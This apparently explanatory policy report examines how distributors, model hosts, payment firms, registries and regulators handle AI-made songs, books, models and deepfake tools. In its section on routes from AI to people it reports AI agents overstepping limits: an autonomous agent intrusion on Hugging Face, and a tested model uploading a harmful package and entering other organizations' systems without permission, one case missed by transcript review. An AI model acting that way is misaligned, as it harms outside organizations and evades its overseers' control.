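DistroKid confirmed removing "a very small number of recordings" in response to claims by Universal. It said it regretted the disruption to artists and was working to minimize it, but it gave no exact number and did not call any removal a mistake. Universal did not immediately respond to ROMBO Magazine's request for comment. Houghton suspects automated sweeps, but DistroKid mentioned only Universal's claims, so these cases are not evidence about AI detectors.

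If the removals came from Universal's list of nearly 2,000 recordings, checking them carefully would have cost only about $20,000. A person paid $20 an hour could have spent half an hour comparing each recording with the song it supposedly copied, and would have seen the release dates.

### DistroKid's answer in court

In October, Universal and Sony also asked a court to make DistroKid reveal how many AI songs it distributes, for use in their separate case against Suno (Houghton, 2026, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*). If they succeed, other distributors may decide it is safer not to keep records from AI detectors, since those records could be used as evidence.

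On December 4, DistroKid asked the Delaware court to dismiss Universal's suit, according to *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026). DistroKid says Universal sued "to hobble DistroKid's superior value proposition" and that the claim of inadequate filtering is "flat-out wrong". It says the complaint gives only five examples, out of a catalogue of tens of millions of tracks, in which it continued to supply a track that no streaming service had flagged. It adds that Universal's own distribution businesses, CD Baby, FUGA and Soundrop, would face the same objections.

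DistroKid also argues that it has no reason to welcome bad actors, because it charges a flat fee and earns nothing from extra uploads. Extra uploads do earn it nothing, but each new account, fraudulent or not, brings in another fee. Universal adds that the volume of uploads raised DistroKid's value. The investment firm CVC agreed in July to buy a majority stake in DistroKid at a valuation of $2 billion.

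According to DistroKid, Universal has more to gain from fake plays than any distributor, since it holds about 35 percent of the market for recorded music. This argument holds only if the fake plays are of Universal's songs. In the earlier example of a $1 million pool and 200 million plays, Universal's 35 percent would earn it $350,000. If bots added 2 million plays of someone else's AI songs, its earnings would fall by about $3,500.

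Universal's response is due on January 15, 2027, and DistroKid's next brief on February 5. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, an American judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers only whether they would break the law. The ruling would therefore not establish whether DistroKid's filtering works, but a refusal to dismiss would let Universal's lawyers demand internal records.

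An earlier suit ended before any court decided how much a distributor has to check. In November 2024 Universal and two other music companies sued the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore for at least $500 million, Music Business Worldwide reported in *UMG sues Believe and TuneCore for $500 million, alleging ‘industrial-scale copyright infringement’*. The parties settled in April 2026 without publishing the terms, according to HotNewHipHop.

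### YouTube's clean-up

YouTube also came under pressure over AI-made videos, but from viewers and critics rather than a lawsuit. In January 2026 it terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that "faceless" creators, who make their own videos but never appear in them, were losing out because YouTube's recommendations now favoured on-camera hosts. YouTube was also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate how much a video seems like AI slop on a five-point scale.

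The faceless creators complained of demotion, and none of them owned any of the 16 channels. Their case shows how a distributor can harm people by relying on an indirect sign of what it wants to know, but not that YouTube removed human work by mistake. Showing a face is weak evidence of human work, since an AI video can include a face and a person can film a landscape. A viewer survey has a similar weakness because it measures suspicion, and listeners have already suspected human musicians such as Lee Neitzel of using AI.

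DistroKid's removals are better evidence that innocent people's work gets removed when intermediaries face more pressure to remove material than to be accurate. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many of the removed recordings infringed.

### What the affected people could do

| Who | What happened | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Sahunta | Album removed, royalties frozen | Customer support, which did not identify the claim; he then posted on Instagram |
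| McGwire | Six songs removed | No message until he contacted DistroKid |
| Doeman Music Group, a small label | Music removed after another person's request | DistroKid told it to settle with that person |
| Owners of the 16 YouTube channels | Channels terminated | YouTube's appeal process for terminated channels |
| Faceless creators on YouTube | Fewer recommendations | None, as there was no decision about a particular video |

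Doeman's case predates the Universal suit. Music Business Worldwide's *DistroKid faces potential class-action lawsuit over how it handles takedown requests* reports Doeman's allegation that DistroKid would not tell Doeman which platforms had received the removal request, even after the other person had stopped responding. If that is right, the weakness in DistroKid's appeals existed before Universal's suit gave the company a reason to remove more.

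American copyright law lets customers appeal when a host removes their material. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host can avoid damages for its customers' infringement if it removes material when the copyright owner sends a proper notice. The customer can then send a counter-notice. To stay protected from the customer's claims, the host must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim is liable for the harm it causes.

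But a musician can't write a useful counter-notice without knowing the accusation, and Sahunta didn't know it. It is also unclear whether Universal's claims were takedown notices or came from the lawsuit itself. DistroKid could fix much of this by forwarding every claim with the names of the claimant and the original recording, which would have let McGwire answer with two dates.

### What the law requires of distributors

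Copyright law asks who owns a song. Governments have written other rules specifically for AI-made goods, and most of them concern origin.

| Law | Who must act | From | Maximum penalty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of AI generators, and organizations that publish deepfakes or certain texts | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Origin |
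| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts and online platforms | February 2024 | 6% of worldwide turnover | Illegal material and fair procedure; for the largest platforms, also wider risks |
| China's labelling measures | Generators, platforms, app stores and uploaders | September 2025 | Depends on other Chinese laws | Origin |
| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended | Large platforms (other duties apply to generators) | January 2027 for platforms | $5,000 per violation, for each day | Origin |
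| Section 230 (United States) | Nobody; it protects hosts | 1996 | None | Most claims over other people's material |

The EU's AI Act places almost no duty on the distributors discussed here. The Act uses "distributor" to mean a company that supplies AI systems, not one that carries songs or books made with them. Article 50 requires the maker of a generator to mark its output in a form that software can read. A business or professional who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. A clone of a famous singer's voice would be a deepfake, but an invented singer probably would not, because the definition requires a resemblance to existing people, places or events.

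Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A summer reading list may not count as a matter of public interest, but if it did, the exemption would not have covered "Heat Index", because no newspaper editor had read it.

The marks could still help distributors indirectly. If Suno marked every song, the marks survived, and the SIQA sample were typical, an aggregator could identify about 90 percent of AI songs without an AI detector. But Article 50 doesn't require aggregators to check for marks. The marking duty may also apply later to older generators, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give those already on the market more time. No fines seem to have been issued under Article 50 yet.

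Under the Digital Services Act, a distributor that hosts illegal material is not liable if it doesn't know about the material, but it must act quickly once it does. The Act does not let governments require hosts to monitor everything they carry. A host that voluntarily searches for illegal material keeps its protection, which removes one reason not to run a detector.

It is also the only one of these laws with strong rules on appeals. A host that removes, demotes or stops paying for an item because it is illegal or breaks the host's rules must tell the customer why, say whether software was involved, and explain how to contest the decision. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also let customers complain for free for at least six months, and may not let software alone decide the complaints. If DistroKid counts as a host, which seems likely because it stores songs at its customers'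 request, a Dublin musician in Sahunta's position would have had a right to know the facts behind the removal. Faceless creators would gain less, because a general change to recommendations is not a decision that a particular creator broke a rule.

The Act barely covers quality, because a bad recipe is not illegal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Apple's App Store, Google Play, YouTube and Amazon's store, must also assess and reduce risks, including those to public health. A regulator could argue that this covers dangerous foraging guides. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Act in December 2025, but over misleading account badges, its record of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not over AI-made goods or wrongful removals.

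China's measures require more of distributors. A platform must check an uploaded file's metadata for a mark and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels the item as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the item as suspected. The separate wording for suspected items makes sense because detectors make mistakes, and wrongly labeling an item as suspected harms its maker less than wrongly labeling it as AI-generated. The "possibly" label for declared items is odd, however, since few people falsely say they used AI.

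App stores in China must ask developers whether an app generates AI material and, if so, check its labelling before release. They don't have to check whether the app gives correct answers. These rules set no fines and leave penalties to existing laws. In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI material. Those actions targeted the people who post, so they don't show how well platforms or app stores do their own checks.

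From January 1, 2027, California will require social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users to detect provenance records that follow a widely adopted standard, such as C2PA's, and let users see them. They may not knowingly remove these records where keeping them is technically feasible. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test would have had to change their practices to comply. The law covers pictures, video and sound but not text, so it doesn't apply to AI-written books. It probably doesn't cover music aggregators or ordinary streaming services either.

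### The American shield for hosts

Elsewhere in the United States, the main rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects distributors. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a customer uploads a false health book to an open-upload shop, an injured reader can sue the author, but the shop will usually avoid liability. Section 230 also protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. A host therefore faces little legal risk whether it keeps a bad item or removes a good one, and has more reason to worry about losing customers than about the law.

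Two limits on the protection explain which claims Universal brought. It doesn't apply to intellectual property claims, so DistroKid can't use it against the copyright allegations. It also doesn't cover a company's own statements, and the deception claim concerns what DistroKid said about itself. If the deception claim succeeds, other distributors could respond by advertising less strict standards instead of adopting stricter ones, because a distributor that promises nothing about AI or fraud has no such promise to break.

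Congress has made one narrow exception for intimate images, including the fakes that nudify apps produce. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It protects platforms that mistakenly remove lawful material in good faith, and it gives uploaders no right to a counter-notice. The short deadline is easy to justify for fake nudes because delay does great harm. Copying the design for songs or books would repeat the problem Sahunta had.

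Weaker protection for hosts would not by itself make them responsible for quality. The law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) recommends shared systems against abuse that do not treat suspected AI use as evidence of abuse, but it does not mention a duty to check facts. American courts have been reluctant to create such a duty even for printed books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States. A federal appeals court held that Putnam had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy, though a publisher could choose to take on that duty.

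## Which AI risks pass through a distributor

AI output reaches people by at least five routes, and distributors see all of the output on only one of them. Putnam could have asked a specialist to read *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* before selling it, but when someone describes a mushroom to a chatbot and asks whether it is edible, no publisher, shop or library handles the answer.

### Five routes from AI to people

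Distributors handle every item they sell or lend, so even if they misjudge some, they have figures nobody else could collect. For example, Deezer counts 90,000 AI-made tracks a day, and Kobo rejects 45 percent of self-published submissions.

A chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked, and usually only the company running the chatbot has a record of it. ChatGPT recommended ten books that don't exist to Marco Buscaglia before any newspaper was involved. If he had wanted the list for his own holiday, he would have discovered the mistake in a bookshop and probably told nobody. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking, scams, influence campaigns and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company shared some of its findings with authorities and other companies. But it was looking for people with bad intentions,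 so a wrong answer to an honest question would not appear in the report. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, not even the developer sees the answers.

Some AI text never leaves the organization that uses it. The closest thing to a count of such text is Pangram's analysis of ICLR peer reviews, which labelled a fifth of them fully AI-generated. Pangram could check them because ICLR publishes its reviews. Outsiders can't check a company's internal memos or contract summaries this way, and there seems to be no comparable figure for them.

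Anyone can put AI-made material, or a tool for making it, on a website without a distributor's approval. But visitors still have to find the site, often through a large platform. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarizes research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X had directed more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026. Websites also depend on service providers, and MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-made pornography, closed in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider, according to Gao and colleagues.

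AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can do harm without showing anyone text or pictures. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion that it said an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. Gil (2026), in *Hugging Face*, reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack, but it was acting as the victim rather than as a distributor protecting its users.

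A distributor normally notices an agent only if the agent uploads something. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one of its models, working as an agent, had uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository during a test. Developers keep fuller records of what their agents do, but those records are hard to search. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic eventually disclosed four cases in which a model entered another organization's system without permission, but its first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, had missed one of them. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases.

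### Other checkpoints in the supply chain

Distributors of finished goods are not the only organizations that can refuse something.

| Checkpoint | What it can see | Who decides | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host (Hugging Face, Civitai) | The model, its description and tools that run on the site | The host's staff | What people do with downloaded copies |
| Payment firm (Stripe, card networks) | Who receives money and for what kind of business | The firm, under its own contracts | Individual items, and anything free |
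| Package registry (npm, PyPI) | The code that programmers upload | The registry's staff | What happens on computers that have already installed it |
| Government review before release | A new model's results on security tests | Government officials | Ordinary mistakes, and models outside the review |

### Sites that host models

A developer can publish an AI model as a file for other people to download and run. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) studies three sites that host such files: Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai. A model is harder to judge than a song or a book because it is also a tool that people can use in ways its maker never intended.

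Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could judge about a model: what the uploader meant it for, how people have already misused it, and what it can do. Reading the uploader's description is easiest, but it relies on the uploader's honesty. In 2023 Civitai, which specializes in image generation, promised human review of new pictures from models marked as representing a real person or a minor. Uploaders marked their own models, so a dishonest one could avoid the review.

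Applying the other two tests requires evidence that hosts often lack. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face a language model trained on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, a notorious source of hate speech. He had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the board. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without the easiest ways to run it. The company then blocked access, and its staff said they could find no licence or access rule that would restrict the model to research.

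*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on Civitai, or 15 percent, were model add-ons built to reproduce a real person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted nearly 35,000 such models on the site, with almost 15 million downloads. Some users wanted harmless fan art, so these figures don't show how many abusive pictures were made.

In June 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine leading image-editing tools on Hugging Face with an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to undress the person. Seven complied, according to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). AI Forensics also put up its own tools, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. It found that 73 percent of the requests were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualize a person.

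Hugging Face reportedly said that it could not filter requests or scan outputs across its whole site. In a letter on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain the technical obstacles and state how many such tools it had found and removed. Six days later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a tool will produce these images. This largely answers the company's objection, because a host can test each tool when someone uploads or changes it instead of monitoring every use. Even if a person spent two minutes testing each of the nearly 500 tools in a separate part of the audit, the work would take about 17 hours and cost about $500 at $30 an hour. A dishonest developer could still upload a tool that passes the test and change it afterwards, as some app developers do.

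The audit is also relevant to laws aimed at apps. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports the argument that Europe's planned ban on nudify apps would miss tools that people access through a model host.

### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai earned money when users generated images, so an abusive model could bring in revenue and make the site's own loss *h* negative. Its card processor changed that incentive in May 2025 by cutting the site off. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from May 23 customers could no longer use cards to start memberships or buy "Buzz", the site's currency for making images. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai banned models of real people the same month, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws.

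Users saved the models before Civitai deleted them and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That equals about 15 percent of the add-ons counted on Civitai. After a journalist sent Hugging Face links to some abusive models, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The ban may still have deterred casual users, some of whom had preferred Civitai because it showed sample pictures for each model.

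Payment firms' pressure on Civitai worked faster than years of criticism, but they do not apply such pressure consistently. Stripe had been processing payments for Civitai, yet it dropped WishTender, a gift-list site popular with sex workers that allows no nudity or adult wording. 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes* calls this hypocritical. A payment firm judges a business as a whole, so its decisions can hurt a site's harmless users as easily as its abusive ones.

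### Package registries

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. Registries such as npm and PyPI let almost anyone publish one, and a single command can install it along with several others it needs. A harmful package can therefore reach computers whose owners have never heard of it. The registry at least holds the package's code, whereas Apple's reviewers normally don't see an app's source code.

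Code that breaks into computers can also help defend them. In 2021 GitHub, which runs npm, removed some sample code from its main site. The code exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail software. Hackers were already using the flaws, but security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists. Many people objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub first proposed removing tools that support ongoing attacks, but after consulting users, it adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.

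The narrower rule suits AI-made packages well because GitHub doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent wrote the code, only whether attackers are using its servers to spread it. But the first victims may have installed the package before GitHub acts.

### Government review before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the US government to examine AI models before their public release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies were to build a classified test of hacking ability, and developers could then ask whether an unreleased model fell under the framework.

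By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but the government soon intervened anyway. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how on June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access. Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days later. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

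Critics with different politics agree that the system is voluntary mainly in name. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it involuntary preapproval in practice. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* objects to its reliance on broad executive discretion. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

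Review matters most for models that developers intend to publish as files, because developers lose control of them once the files are out (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But a test of hacking ability would not catch invented references or bad recipes. Models below the top level would escape review altogether, though they are good enough to write a dangerous foraging guide.

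### What distributors could supply to overseers

Regulators and researchers know little about how often AI-made goods go wrong. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), relies on press coverage and has an AI-generated summary. A dangerous book that no journalist writes about is unlikely to appear in such a monitor.

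Distributors could report how many items they examined, how many they withdrew, and why, so that others could calculate withdrawal rates. They would need common categories, which Deezer's and Spotify's current totals lack. A monthly count of health books withdrawn for dangerous errors would be more useful than a total for "AI slop".

Distributors could also help trace producers. Readers saw Coral Hart's 21 pen names as separate authors, but Amazon could see that they belonged to one person if she used one account. Tracing works only if the distributor checks identities. Gorwa and Veale found that some model hosts asked downloaders for contact details but did not verify them. A regulator investigating a harmful item needs the producer's real name, but the public usually doesn't, so a distributor can let a writer publish anonymously and still know who she is.

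A distributor can withdraw a file most quickly while it still controls access to the copies. Hoopla can remove a false mushroom guide from every library at once, but Civitai couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. Model hosts could limit re-uploads by sharing the hashes of files they have removed. Hugging Face could have recognized the 5,000 models from Civitai this way if the files were unchanged. Slightly altering a file would defeat the check, though not everyone would bother.

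Samples would probably be distributors' most valuable contribution. AI Forensics had to build its own tools to learn what visitors to Hugging Face wanted, and researchers studying Amazon's books have worked from previews and outside sales data. Suppose a bookseller gave researchers 1,000 health books chosen at random and specialists found dangerous errors in 50. The true rate among all the bookseller's health books, by people or AI, would probably be between about 4 and 6.5 percent. A second sample, of refused items, would show how often the bookseller rejected good ones. Anthropic set a recent precedent by agreeing to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access to transcripts and staff to investigate the company's security incidents.

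### Objections to relying on these checkpoints

Companies that can withdraw dangerous goods can also suppress lawful speech. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Such satire would be lawful in many countries, but staff cited the licence of a small underlying component, which banned political use. The company later said that the rights holder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. GitHub had apparently refused to remove similar tools worldwide after a Chinese request in 2021.

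Public records and help with appeals reduce this danger. Hugging Face had published ten removal requests by November 2023, though it blacked out parts of the one about Xi. GitHub publishes such requests in full and set up a $1 million fund in 2020 to help developers fight unjustified copyright claims. DistroKid's customers had no such help when their songs disappeared.

Because a few companies process most online payments, a bad decision by one of them is harder for sellers to escape. Mastercard's rules let it restrict any transaction that it thinks may harm its brand. When card companies pressured Itch.io over adult games in 2025, the small game shop had "limited ability to push back" compared with Valve, which runs the much larger Steam, according to PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'*. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of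 Video Games* accepts that Civitai's models caused real harm but objects to the same firms deciding which games people can buy.

Reporting duties could increase this concentration because large firms can afford them more easily. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. Regulators could ask small distributors only for a yearly count and a contact for urgent complaints, and reserve sampling for the largest. But a small host can distribute thousands of abusive models, so the exemption should depend partly on what the host carries.

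Some harm also happens before any distributor could act. Somebody who makes a fake nude picture and sends it privately to blackmail the person shown never submits it to a shop. In the attack on Hugging Face, the malicious dataset ran code on a server while the company's software processed it, and nobody else had to download it. A distributor that opens uploads to check them takes the same risk, so it should open them on computers isolated from its other systems.
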